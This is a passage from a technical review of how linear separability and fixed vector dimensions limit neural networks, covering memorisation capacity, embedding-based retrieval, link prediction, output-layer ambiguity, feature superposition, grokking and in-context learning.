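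A stricter test can turn this gradual decline into a sudden drop. Basareh and colleagues count a model as successful only if it gets every fact right, so a model that misses one fact in 10,000 fails, as does one that misses half. They report the smallest width that succeeds, which does not show how abrupt the change from success to failure is.

Limited training time also makes the limit harder to locate, because fitting slows as a model nears capacity. Song and Ye found that the time to memorise random labels grows exponentially with the fraction of capacity in use. Their fitted curve gives about 37 passes through the data at 10% of capacity and about 3,100 at 50%. At the end of Tan and colleagues' longest runs, their readings were still rising by 2 to 7% with each doubling of training time. Tuning also affects the result. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch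 size, the required width grew roughly as the three-quarters power of the number of facts instead of its logarithm.

### Language models on the far side of the limit

Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary text and saw double descent. Test performance got worse as the information in the training set approached the model's capacity, and improved rapidly once the information exceeded it. They suggest that a model without room to store each passage separately has to rely on patterns that passages share.

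Large language models are far beyond this point. Morris and colleagues give the example of a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens that take up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 3.6 gigabytes of arbitrary data, roughly one two-thousandth of the size of its training text. It therefore cannot fit that text exactly, although it can memorise particular passages and predict much of the rest from regularities. Image classifiers, by contrast, often have room to fit every label they train on. Even if the text could be compressed to a tenth of its size, a model ten times larger could store only about a twentieth of the compressed version. Enlarging such a model therefore lets it store more but does not take it across the interpolation threshold.

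## What a vector of fixed size can express at the output

A network often has to express its answer through a single vector of a few thousand numbers, however many parameters it has. Each possible answer has a fixed vector of its own, and its score is the inner product of the two vectors. In search by *embeddings* (vectors that represent texts), the system compares a query's vector with the stored vectors of documents. A link predictor completes facts in a database, such as which drugs treat a given disease, by comparing one vector with those of all the entities. A language model compares its last hidden vector with a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary. The possible answers can outnumber the dimensions a million to one, so one might expect Cover's threshold to be a severe limit.

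### When the items can move too

Suppose a table has a row for each query and a column for each item, with a plus where the item is a correct answer and a minus elsewhere. The *sign rank* of the table is the smallest dimension in which some choice of query and item vectors gives every inner product the right sign. Each row labels the items, and the query vector defines the hyperplane that must separate the pluses from the minuses. If the item vectors were fixed, this would be the problem that Cover solved. But training can also arrange the item vectors to suit the labelings in the table.

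Five dimensions are enough to realise every possible pair from any number of items. With 1,000 items, the load in five dimensions is 200 items per dimension, so a random labeling has practically no chance of being realisable. But a table with one row for every pair contains only 499,500 of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labelings. Cover's formula gives 999,002 realisable labelings in just three dimensions, so the count does not rule out realising all the pairs there, although three dimensions turn out to be too few.

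### Any number of items in 2k + 1 dimensions

To make every set of k items retrievable, give each item i its own number tᵢ and place it at (1, tᵢ, tᵢ², …, tᵢ²ᵏ). Its inner product with a query vector is then a polynomial in tᵢ whose coefficients are the query's coordinates. For a set S of k items, use the coefficients of

ε − Π (t − tⱼ)², with the product taken over all items j in S.

The product is zero at the items in S and positive at all others. The items in S therefore score ε, and the others score below zero if ε is small enough. The polynomial has degree 2k, so it has 2k + 1 coefficients, however many items there are.

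When each query selects a single item (k = 1) and the items are at t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, item t has the vector (1, t, t²). With ε = ½, the query for item 3 is (−8.5, 6, −1). Item 3 scores −8.5 + 18 − 9 = 0.5, items 2 and 4 score −0.5, and item 10 scores −48.5. Three dimensions would still be enough for a million items. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, trace a close variant of this construction to a 1985 paper by Noga Alon, Peter Frankl and Vojtěch Rödl.

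The construction is consistent with Cover's theorem because a hyperplane can realise only labelings that switch at most 2k times along the curve. Kowalczyk's arrangement also limits the number of switches. Any set of k items produces at most 2k switches, whereas a random labeling of a million items has about half a million.

With 2k dimensions the task is impossible once there are at least 3k + 1 items. Any 2k + 1 item vectors in 2k dimensions are linearly dependent, so some weighted sum of them is zero. No query can give positive scores to the items with positive weights and negative scores to those with negative weights, because the weighted sum of the scores would then be positive instead of zero. The opposite sign pattern fails for the same reason. One of the two patterns has at most k pluses, so it is part of the row for some set of k items.

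The sign rank of this table is therefore exactly 2k + 1. There is a step between 2k and 2k + 1 dimensions, but no threshold in the number of items. If only the order of the scores matters, 2k dimensions are enough, because the first coordinate is the same for every item and shifts all the scores equally.

### What a margin costs

The construction works only if the system can distinguish extremely similar scores. Suppose 1,000 items are evenly spaced between t = −1 and t = 1, and all vectors are scaled to length 1. For some pairs, the lowest score in the pair exceeds the highest score outside it by less than 2 × 10⁻¹¹, too little for 32-bit arithmetic to resolve reliably. Doubling the number of items makes this gap about 16 times smaller for pairs and about 2²ᵏ times smaller for sets of k items.

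Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, derived a limit for systems that need a margin. All vectors have length 1, and every item in the set must score at least 2γ higher than every item outside it. Take two different sets, and choose one item that only the first contains and one that only the second contains. The first set's query must score the first item 2γ higher than the second item, and the second set's query must do the reverse. The difference between the two item vectors has length at most 2, so this is possible only if the query vectors are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the query vectors therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes gives

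binom(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

for n items in d dimensions. The minimum dimension implied by this bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. For pairs and γ = 0.1, it is 12 for a million items and 17 for a billion.

With a million items, no number of dimensions can provide a margin of γ = 0.1 for every set of 100 or 1,000. The average vector of 100 randomly chosen items typically lies within about 0.1 of the average of all the others, so no query of length 1 can score all 100 items 0.2 higher than the rest, as this margin requires. In general, the largest possible margin for sets of k items is about 1/(2√k), a value that Bangachev and colleagues proved for the case where all queries share one cut-off. The bound at γ = 0.1 is 425 dimensions for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000, while the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096. Weller and colleagues take such figures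 as evidence that practical embeddings are too small, but the figures are for a margin that larger embeddings could not provide either.

| Items per set (k) | Dimensions needed with no margin | Largest possible margin | Minimum dimensions for a margin of 0.1 (a million items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.35 | 12 |
| 10 | 21 | 0.16 | 52 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.05 | impossible |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.016 | impossible |

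Bangachev and colleagues also showed that the number of dimensions needed for a margin of this largest order is proportional to k log(n/k). In fewer dimensions, their upper limit on the margin shrinks gradually as items are added. The best known constructions have much smaller margins than this limit, so the exact trade-off is still open, but these results don't suggest a sudden failure at some number of items.

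The logarithm helps explain why search by embeddings works. Bangachev and colleagues give the example of DPR, a text retriever with 768 dimensions that performs well on about 20 million passages. Deployed models have far more dimensions than the known lower bounds require for small sets, but the comparison is less clear for sets with hundreds of members because the constant in front of k log(n/k) is unknown.

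### What training finds

Weller and colleagues also looked for the limit experimentally. They dropped the text and the network, and adjusted the query and item vectors directly by gradient descent to make every pair of items retrievable. For each dimension they added items one at a time until training no longer got every pair right, and called that number of items the *critical n*. The results closely fit a cubic curve:

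critical n ≈ −10.5 + 4.03d + 0.052d² + 0.0037d³.

This gives about 100 items at 18 dimensions. Extrapolating far beyond the measurements gives 4 million at 1,024 dimensions and 250 million at 4,096. Weller and colleagues concluded that even the largest embeddings could not represent all pairs in a web-scale collection, and that real models must do worse than vectors fitted directly to the answers.

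But five dimensions are enough for any number of items, so the critical n must reflect how the vectors were trained. Weller and colleagues used InfoNCE, a loss that compares the scores of a query's right answers with the scores of all items together. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with both InfoNCE and a sigmoid loss, which is computed separately for each query–item pair. They saw the same trend with InfoNCE, but with the sigmoid loss the dimension needed stayed close to five, almost regardless of the number of items. This is probably because the vectors that minimise the sigmoid loss are exactly those that separate right answers from wrong ones by a margin, which isn't true of InfoNCE.

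The cubic curve therefore describes one training method, and extrapolating it gives little evidence of what embeddings of a given size can represent. The critical n is also only the point where training first fails to get every pair right. It doesn't show whether accuracy collapses there or just dips below 100%.

### LIMIT, a simple search task that models fail

To test real models, Weller and colleagues built a data set called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that a fictional person likes. Each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing, and exactly two documents answer it. These answers all come from the same 46 documents, and the queries cover almost all of the 1,035 possible pairs.

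The embedding models tested had between 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions and struggled to place even 20% of the right documents in their top 100 results. In a smaller version with only the 46 documents, the best model found fewer than 60% of the right documents in its top two results. None solved the task even when allowed 20 results, enough for random picks to find 43% of the right documents. By contrast, BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, scored almost perfectly on the full version. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model given all 46 documents and 1,000 queries at once, answered every query correctly.

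Scores rose with the number of dimensions, which Weller and colleagues interpret as evidence of a dimensional limit. But vectors trained directly on the pairs could represent the small version in 12 dimensions, and the polynomial construction needs only five. These models have at least 1,000, so a lack of dimensions can't explain why they fail. Training on similar examples with other attributes hardly helped, raising the share of right documents that ranked in the top ten from near zero to at most 2.8%.

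Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, separated the two possible causes. They kept each model's document vectors fixed and searched for the best possible vector for each query. A query vector works if its inner product with every right document's vector is larger than with any wrong document's, so finding one is a linear separation problem. They tested 20 data sets from LIMIT and two collections of more realistic tasks, BRIGHT and BEIR. On nearly all of them, the best query vectors retrieved at least 95% of the right documents, even with document vectors from DistilBERT, a small 768-dimensional model. The main exception was a data set where a typical query has 529 right documents.

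The models' own query vectors rarely found more than half of the relevant documents and often found less than a quarter. Fine-tuning fitted the training queries but did not carry over to new ones. On LIMIT, the fine-tuned Qwen3-Embedding-4B, whose vectors have 2,560 dimensions, found every relevant document for its training queries but only 6.8% for new queries. A fine-tuned model that keeps a separate vector for each token found 99.8%, possibly because it can match a word in the query directly to the same word in a document.

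The results show that suitable query vectors exist and that the models fail to produce them. The high ceiling doesn't show that the document vectors are good, because 50,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would do just as well on LIMIT. The sum of two random directions has an inner product of about 1 with each of them and rarely more than 0.25 with any other.

Wikum and colleagues also proved that this can be a hard learning problem. They constructed a search task that a small network could perform perfectly, but any learner given only approximate averages of the data would need exponentially many of them to do appreciably better than guessing. In that task, changing one word of a query can change the right answers completely. Such barriers are therefore possible, but LIMIT's difficulty may have another cause.

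Performance falls more abruptly on some tasks than on others as the embedding dimension shrinks. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) studies comparisons of the form "A is closer to B than to C". It proves that even when some number of dimensions can satisfy every comparison, reducing that number by a constant factor can, in the worst case, lower accuracy to nearly 50%, which a single dimension already guarantees. In ordinary search, performance appears to change more gradually. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) varied the embedding dimension below and above the width of the underlying network, and fitted scaling laws that accurately predict search performance.

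### Predicting links between entities

A *knowledge graph* stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as a drug, "treats" and a disease. To predict missing facts, many models turn the subject and relation into one vector and score every entity by the inner product of its own vector with that one. Industrial graphs have roughly 10⁵ to 10⁹ entities, and the vectors have 10² to 10⁴ dimensions. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini, 2026) distinguishes the ability to represent every possible graph from the ability to represent a particular one.

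Representing every possible graph requires at least as many dimensions as there are entities, because every labeling of the entities must be realisable. Real models have several orders of magnitude fewer dimensions, but no application needs to represent every possible graph.

For a particular graph, the minimum number of dimensions needed to get every sign right is the sign rank of its table. Computing sign rank is NP-hard, and no efficient method is known, but the polynomial construction gives an upper limit of 2c + 1 dimensions when no query has more than c right answers. For example, 101 dimensions are enough for a graph with at most 50 right answers per query, however many entities it has.

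For queries with many right answers, this limit can be far too pessimistic. If the entities are ordered along the curve by nationality, even millions of citizens of one country form a single block with at most two switches. However, other relations may require different orders.

The requirement is much stricter if the model must give all right answers to a query one score and all wrong answers another. Badreddine and colleagues show that the number of dimensions must then be at least the ordinary rank of the table minus one. If n queries each have a different single answer, three dimensions are enough to give right and wrong answers scores of opposite sign, but the stricter requirement takes at least n − 1.

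Badreddine and colleagues replaced the linear output layer with a mixture of output distributions, which removes the rank limit. The new layer improved the rankings and the predicted probabilities on large, dense graphs, which suggests that the linear layer limits models on such graphs. But because the sign rank of a real graph is unknown, the gain could also come from making good solutions easier to find. The bounds also don't predict a sudden drop in accuracy, since a model one dimension short of the sign rank might get only one entry wrong.

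### Sets of equally valid next tokens

After "the cat sat on the", a language model should give substantial probability to several continuations. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, asked how many such sets an output layer can store. In their model, each context has a random vector of h numbers and its own random set of valid tokens. The valid tokens make up a share ρ of the vocabulary, and the layer must score them all above the rest. The number of contexts it can store is about

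h / (ρ(1 − ρ)),

apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

A simple way of setting the weights shows that roughly this many can be stored. It adds each context's vector to the weights of that context's valid tokens, then subtracts ρ times the vector from the weights of all tokens. When a context comes up again, its own contribution puts its valid tokens ahead by 1. The contributions of the other contexts act as noise, with variance about Nρ(1 − ρ)/h for N contexts. The ranking is correct as long as the noise is well below 1, so N can be at most on the order of h/(ρ(1 − ρ)).

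No other choice of weights can do much better, by a counting argument like Cover's. The sign of a linear function of the weights determines whether one token outscores another in a given context. The number of sign patterns the weights can produce grows only as a power of N, while the number of possible assignments of valid tokens grows exponentially with N.

With h = 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives about 410 million contexts if each has one valid token, 4.1 million if each has 100, and 16,384 if each has half the vocabulary. The last figure is 4h, which is the same order as Cover's limit of 2h, as expected, because each token's weights then have to separate the contexts into two random halves.

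Zucchet and colleagues tested this on output layers with 128 dimensions and 128 tokens. Trained layers stored about 1,028 contexts when each had four valid tokens and 385 when each had sixteen. Both numbers are between a quarter and a third of what the formula gives without its constants. The proven upper and lower limits differ by logarithmic factors, which is too wide a gap to determine whether the threshold is sharp.

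Language models train on far more contexts than an output layer could store if each context's continuations were arbitrary, but similar contexts in real text can share a vector and a set of continuations.

A different limit applies if the rest of the network can place the context vectors anywhere. Zucchet and colleagues proved that the output layer can then represent every set of k equally likely tokens exactly when h is at least 2k, so the threshold in dimension is sharp. The construction is again the polynomial one, without the constant coordinate. With 4,096 dimensions the limit is 2,048 equally likely tokens, which seems more than most contexts need, but the margins near this limit are tiny. Zucchet and colleagues also showed that h of order k log(V/k), where V is the size of the vocabulary, is enough to tolerate small errors in the context vectors.

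In trained models the effect of ambiguity is gradual. Zucchet and colleagues trained small transformers on text in which the true probability of each next word was known. Among contexts that were equally frequent in the training data, predictions got worse as the number of plausible next words rose. Widening the vectors improved predictions in highly ambiguous contexts but hardly at all where only one word was possible. Zucchet and colleagues found a similar decline in OLMo-2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, using a 13-billion-parameter model's predictions in place of the unknown true probabilities. Ambiguous contexts also take longer to learn and give noisier training signals, so the width of the vector explains only part of the decline.

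### How many features a layer can hold

Later layers can also read information from a hidden layer through inner products. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, each feature of a text, such as being about dogs, has its own direction in a layer, and the layer's activations are the sum of the directions of the features present. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calculates how many features d units can hold if at most k of m possible features are present at once and a linear probe must recover each feature's value to within a fixed error.

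To represent m features of which at most k are present at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is provably enough, and nearly as many are necessary. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, far beyond two per dimension. More dimensions are needed when many features are present at once, because each one slightly disturbs the readings of all the others, and in the worst case k disturbances add up. Each disturbance must therefore be smaller than about 1/k, and keeping the overlaps between random directions that small takes on the order of k² log m dimensions.

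A nonlinear decoder needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions, the same order as search with the largest possible margin. In search, the query vector for a set can be any vector, but here the activations must be the plain sum of the features' directions. This restriction and the linear readout together raise the number of dimensions needed from about k to about k². Garg and colleagues also extended the lower bound to features that are either present or absent, and found that adding a cut-off and a nonlinear function to each probe does not increase the number of features much.

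Suppose their construction with random directions is used in a layer with 4,096 units and a million possible features, and each reading must be accurate enough to tell whether the feature is present. The proof guarantees correct readings for every combination of up to four features. For a typical combination, the disturbances largely cancel, so the same layer can give correct readings for around 40. The readings gradually become less accurate as more features are present, so there is no reason to expect a sudden loss. Nobody knows whether deployed models are close to this limit, because there is no reliable count of their features or of how many are present at once.

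## Separability and sudden changes during training

A network's accuracy can jump during training even though its size and data stay the same. The best-known case is *grokking*, which Power and colleagues reported in 2022. They trained a transformer on arithmetic with remainders. It soon fitted all its training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. After much more training, its accuracy on new examples rose to nearly 100%.

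### A model in which the threshold governs grokking

Grokking can occur even in logistic regression, which learns no features. Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, studied two classes of points that differ in a single coordinate, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The other d coordinates are noise with standard deviation σ. A classifier gives the informative coordinate a weight b and the noise coordinates a vector of weights s. The ideal classifier ignores the noise, so s should be negligible compared with b.

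Reflecting every minus point through the origin, as in Wendel's problem, makes the informative coordinate +1 for all points and does not change the distribution of the noise. All points now share one label, and the classifier is correct on a point with noise x if b + s·x is positive. For a new point, s·x is random, with standard deviation σ|s|, where |s| is the length of s. The accuracy on new points is therefore Φ(b/(σ|s|)), where Φ is the area under the bell curve, as in Gardner's formula. It approaches 100% only if b/|s| grows without bound.

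The informative coordinate always separates the full data. The important question is whether the noise alone could also separate them, meaning that some vector s gives s·x > 0 for every training point. Beck and colleagues call this separability from the origin. It holds exactly when the random points all lie in one hemisphere, so for large d it stops holding once N exceeds 2d, or d/N falls below ½.

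Suppose there are fewer than two training points per noise dimension (a load below 2), so that the noise alone can separate the training data. On separable data, the weights of logistic regression grow without bound, and their direction approaches the one with the widest margin. Using the noise widens this margin, so the classifier continues to use it. If the noise alone separates the points with margin M, the ratio b/|s| tends to 1/M, and accuracy on new points tends to Φ(1/(σM)). With the margin from Gardner's formula and σ = 5, this limiting accuracy is about 95% at a load of 1.92 but only 55% at a load of 1.25. The final accuracy therefore falls continuously, without a jump at the threshold, as the load drops below 2.

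With more than two points per noise dimension, every choice of s pushes some training points towards the wrong side. Making s longer pushes them further and eventually raises the training loss, so s settles at a finite length. The informative weight b grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of training time. It eventually becomes much larger than s, and accuracy on new points approaches 100%.

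The proof uses the fact that, late in training, each point contributes about e^(−b − s·x) to the loss, which is e^(−b) times a term that depends only on s. A growing b therefore slows the changes in s but does not alter its path, so s has the same limit as it would without the informative coordinate. As in ordinary logistic regression, that limit is finite exactly when the noise cannot separate the points.

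#### Why the delay grows without limit

Just above two points per dimension, the noise can almost separate the training data. The remaining points are pushed far enough the wrong way to matter only when s is very long, so the final length of s grows without limit as the number of points per dimension falls toward 2. If the noise is strong, s also changes much faster than b, by a factor of σ² in suitable units. The classifier then fits its training points mostly through the noise, and its accuracy on new points stays low until b catches up with s. This can take an extremely long time because b grows only logarithmically.

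Beck and colleagues calculated the delay for a simplified model with just two points on a line. When the noise is strong, the time needed to reach a given low test loss, divided by the time needed to reach the same training loss, is proportional to

exp(½ ln²(1 − 2/α)).

This factor is about 14 at a load of 2.22 and about 40,000 at a load of 2.02. At least under plain gradient descent, the delay becomes arbitrarily long only if the load is close to 2 and the noise is strong. With Adam, a common training method that adapts the step size for each weight, grokking was pronounced even at σ = 1.

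In the main simulations, with 40,000 points and σ = 5, the delay was substantial only when the load approached 2 from above. The threshold is very sharp at this size, so at a load of 2.08 (19,200 noise dimensions) the noise has practically no chance of separating the points. Beck and colleagues used only 400 points to measure how the delay varies with the load, and averaged over 100 data sets. With 400 points and a load of 2.08, the noise can still separate about a fifth of random data sets.

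The training curves differ somewhat from those of Power and colleagues. Under gradient descent, accuracy on new points rises from the start instead of staying at chance at first. Beck and colleagues reproduced the flat start by using Adam and moving the load closer to 2.

In this model, the classifier generalises perfectly when the training data are *inseparable*. Adding noise dimensions makes the data easier to separate but the classifier worse, while adding enough data makes the classifier perfect. This is the opposite of the idea that a network acquires an ability once it has enough dimensions to separate its inputs. N and d are fixed during training, so the data stay on one side of the threshold throughout, including during the late rise in accuracy. The load determines which solution the classifier approaches and how long it takes.

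Perfect generalisation also requires the informative coordinate to be almost free of noise. When Beck and colleagues added noise to it, the final accuracy fell below 100%, but the delay remained. The delay also remained with several other noise distributions and when 1% or 5% of the points had the opposite label.

#### Does other grokking work this way?

Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking generally happens near a critical point, where the stable solution switches between one that merely fits the training data and one that generalises. Physicists call similar delays "critical slowing down". The same team had earlier found such a delay in linear regression, where the critical load is one data point per dimension. They also point out that grokking in the original arithmetic experiments was strongest when the share of examples used for training was close to the minimum needed for perfect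 generalisation.

These parallels are suggestive, but many systems slow down near a critical point, for different reasons. Beck and colleagues say they cannot prove the conjecture, and they do not claim that the critical point must involve separability. Their model has no hidden layers, so the points it classifies stay fixed. Training a network with hidden layers changes the representations as well as the classifier, and can make the representations more separable.

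### Features that improve before accuracy does

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) measured this change directly in *Two Speeds of Learning*. They treated each network as an encoder that produces the last layer's activations, followed by a linear readout. During training they tracked the critical dimension d_crit, which is lower when the classes are easier to separate.

The experiments used three tasks on which networks are known to grok. In modular addition, the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. In permutation composition, it finds the combined effect of two reorderings of five objects, with 120 possible answers. In sparse parity, it receives 40 inputs, each +1 or −1, and must find the parity of a fixed set of three of them without being told which three.

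Kumar and colleagues proposed an influential explanation of grokking in 2023, in which a network first fits its training data with nearly fixed features and only later reorganises them. On a strict reading, d_crit should stay flat at first and drop when test accuracy starts to rise. Chou and colleagues instead found that d_crit fell throughout training. Roughly 20–80% of its total fall on training data, and roughly 5–50% on test data, happened before test accuracy began to rise, depending on the task and the type of network.

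These ranges are wide. Accuracy clearly lagged behind the features where half the improvement on test data came before the rise, but where only 5% did, the pattern is close to what the older explanation predicts. Overall, the results are stronger evidence against completely dormant features than against a late burst of feature learning.

A gradual fall in d_crit could still cause a sudden rise in accuracy if accuracy depended on d_crit falling below some critical value. Showing this would require finding that accuracy rises at a predictable value of d_crit in different networks. The measurements also cannot show when whole classes first become separable, because Chou and colleagues compared classes in pairs and used only 30 inputs from each, so that these samples would be separable in the full layer.

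#### A readout that runs ahead

If the features improve steadily, something else must keep test accuracy low. Chou and colleagues argue that the readout learns faster than the encoder, so it fits the training examples with whatever features are available, before those features are good enough for new inputs. Test accuracy rises once the encoder has improved them enough.

As evidence, they measured how closely similarities between activations match the labels. Under simplifying assumptions, this measure indicates how quickly a new linear readout would start to learn from the current features. Before grokking, it was much higher on training inputs than on test inputs. The gap peaked around the time the network had fitted its training data and faded as grokking finished. The gap was much smaller in comparable runs without grokking.

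However, this measure depends only on the activations, not on the network's readout. The gap shows that the encoder has organised the training inputs better than the test inputs. This is consistent with a readout learning from features that work mainly on the training data, but the encoder itself may also be overfitting. The results show more directly that the network improves at different speeds on training and test inputs than that different parts of it learn at different speeds.

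#### When the delay comes from damaged features

In a well-known example of grokking on MNIST's handwritten digits, the experimenters multiplied the network's initial weights by more than four and trained it on only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. Chou and colleagues call this example spurious. Test accuracy eventually rose to about 80%, but a support vector machine, a standard linear-margin method, can reach nearly 98% on the task.

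Before test accuracy rose, d_crit went up and the accuracy of a linear probe went down, so training was making the features worse. The gap between training and test accuracy was much larger for the network than for the probe, which suggests that the readout was overfitting. With normal initial weights and the full training set, the delay and these signs of damage disappeared. A delayed rise in test accuracy can therefore result from features that improve slowly or from damage that the network later recovers from.

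Chou and colleagues found similar signs in double descent during training, which they induced by giving some training images wrong labels. As test accuracy fell, d_crit rose, and a probe trained on the features predicted the correct labels more accurately than the network's own readout did. Without the wrong labels, test accuracy did not dip.

### When separability itself appears suddenly

Separability can appear abruptly when a network learns a new computation. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) asked in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* why a hyperplane can often separate true from false statements in a language model's activations. They trained a small one-layer transformer on pairs of artificial facts, each with a subject and an attribute. Both attributes were correct in 99% of the sequences and random in the rest, so if the first statement was false, the second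 attribute was probably wrong too.

The network memorised the correct attributes within 1,000 batches of 128 sequences, but it still confidently predicted the correct attribute for the second statement when the first was false. True and false contexts abruptly became separable with a linear probe after about 7,500 batches, or nearly a million sequences. At roughly the same time, the network learned to be less confident after a false statement.

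The separation depended on *normalisation*, a standard step that rescales each activation vector to a fixed length. A probe did no better than always guessing the more common class just before this step, but succeeded just after it. Ravfogel and colleagues explain this with a simplified transformer in which the contributions of a subject and its attribute partly cancel if they belong together, so a true statement produces a shorter vector than a false one. They prove that, in this model, a hyperplane separates the two kinds of vector only after normalisation.

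Rescaling vectors can make two classes linearly separable when they weren't before. For example, suppose true statements produce the vector (1, 0) and false ones produce (1, 3) or (1, −3). The true vector is halfway between the two false ones, so no line can separate it from them. Scaling every vector to length 1 leaves the true vector at (1, 0) but moves the false ones to about (0.32, 0.95) and (0.32, −0.95). A cut-off on the first coordinate now separates the true vector from the false ones.

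As with the product coordinate that makes XOR separable, a nonlinear step moves the points, and the network has to learn activations for which that step is useful. The number of dimensions and the set of sequences to separate stay the same throughout training, so the sudden appearance of separability is not a case of crossing Cover's threshold. In the experiments, the sequences were also separable at the end of training across different widths and numbers of facts, except in the narrowest model, which had 32 dimensions.

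How soon the separation appeared depended on how much it could improve the network's predictions. When there are very many possible attributes, knowing whether the context is true reduces the expected loss on the second attribute by at most 0.08 bits per prediction if 99% of sequences are true, and by at most 0.011 bits if 99.9% are. The separation took longer to appear at 99.9%. When every training sequence was true, the separation could not improve predictions, and it never appeared in the fully trainable model.

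In small transformers trained on simple English statements, fast memorisation was again followed by separation. The change was gradual in Pythia-6.9B, a 6.9-billion-parameter language model trained on ordinary text. Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on copies of the model saved at different stages of training, to tell whether the preceding statements were true. The score below is the probability that a probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance.

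| Training step | Correct completions of facts | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

The two abilities improved together for much of training, and there was no evidence that normalisation created the separation. The small transformer shows one way a truth direction can appear suddenly, but the large model seems to have acquired its truth direction differently.

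#### A jump across layers

A sudden rise in accuracy and a sudden appearance of separability can also be separate events in the same network. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) trains small transformers to predict a row of binary cells, each updated by applying XOR to its own value and those of its two neighbours. One of the eight possible input patterns receives no direct training signal, so the network can learn the missing answer only through the errors that a mistake there causes at later steps.

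Accuracy on the hidden pattern stayed near 0% until accuracy on the other patterns passed about 85%, and then rose sharply. Many runs never got that far, and only 8 of 80 succeeded within 50 passes through the data. Gray attributes the sudden rise to noise, because errors caused by the hidden pattern are hard to detect while the network is still making many others.

In successful networks, a linear probe for the XOR result went from chance accuracy after the first layer to 98.4% after the second. These measurements compare layers in trained networks, so they don't show when the result became linearly separable during training, or whether that coincided with the rise in the networks' own accuracy.

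### Limits of speed and limits of capacity

A network may fail to use a solution because it lacks the capacity for it or because it learns another solution first. Either can produce an abrupt change as the amount or diversity of data varies. An experimenter can distinguish the two by changing how fast the network learns each solution while keeping its architecture the same. This should shift the point at which the abrupt change occurs only if that point depends on learning speed, because a point set by capacity should move only when the architecture changes.

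In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found evidence of both kinds of boundary in one small transformer. They trained it on sequences of ten symbols from a fixed collection of *Markov chains*, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. The network could memorise the chains, recognise which one had produced a sequence and recall its probabilities. Or it could estimate the probabilities from the symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol in the sequence. Only the second method works on chains outside the collection.

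#### A boundary set by speed

The network memorised its training chains when there were fewer than about 94 and abruptly learned the general method when there were more. The boundary was sharp in the sense that few runs ended between these two outcomes. When Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on 94 chains, some learned the general method early and the others had not learned it after 50,000 steps.

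Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, while the general method takes about the same time regardless. The network also relies more on whichever method starts to predict well first, so the parts that implement the other method have less influence on the output and receive a weaker training signal.

Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the speeds. They slowed the learning of one component of the general method without changing what the network could compute, and the boundary roughly doubled, so the original 94 chains were not the most the network had room for. When they instead sped up memorisation by telling a later layer which chain had produced the sequence, the boundary rose about tenfold. The first experiment is the clearer test because the second also gave the network extra information.

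The general method also appears suddenly during training, for a reason unrelated to separability. One attention layer has to give each position information about the previous symbol, and the next layer has to find earlier positions whose previous symbol matches the current one. Each part is nearly useless without the other. Small statistical biases in the sequences slowly strengthen both, and once both are strong enough, the loss drops steeply. In a simplified model, the time before this drop is proportional to N/log N for sequences of length N, which Gibson and colleagues confirmed in simulations. A jump can therefore be precisely predictable without involving a capacity limit.

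#### A boundary set by capacity

When trained on more than 94 chains but fewer than about 7,000, the network first learned the general method and later switched to memorisation, which predicts the training chains better because it needs less of a sequence to identify which chain produced it. The switch came later as the number of chains increased, and the waiting time appeared to become infinite at around 7,000. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains that the network memorised, put the limit at about 5,000. Both figures are extrapolations, because no experiment can run long enough to show that a network will never memorise.

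Gibson and colleagues attribute this upper boundary to limited capacity. When the network memorises, it averages information about neighbouring symbols over the sequence into a single vector, which identifies the chain. Replacing this vector with one from another sequence made the network predict according to that sequence's chain. Later layers must turn the vector into the right probabilities, which they can do for only a limited number of chains.

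To test which parts matter, Gibson and colleagues built a smaller model that could memorise chains in this way but could not use the general method found in the transformer. The number of chains it could usefully memorise grew roughly exponentially with the dimension of the vector, up to about 100 dimensions, which is enough to hold every transition probability of a chain. Removing one layer from the part that decodes the vector cut this number about tenfold, while adding a layer to the part that creates the vector made little difference.

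This is a limit on what a vector of given size can represent, but it doesn't follow Cover's rule of two points per dimension. The decoder is nonlinear, so it doesn't have to separate the chains with a single hyperplane, and the exponential growth shows how large an effect this can have. The link to the full transformer is still an inference, because Gibson and colleagues varied these dimensions and layers in the smaller model. To confirm it directly, one would have to show that the boundary near 7,000 moves when the transformer's own dimensions change but not when only its learning speeds do.

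## Whether separability thresholds explain sudden capability gains

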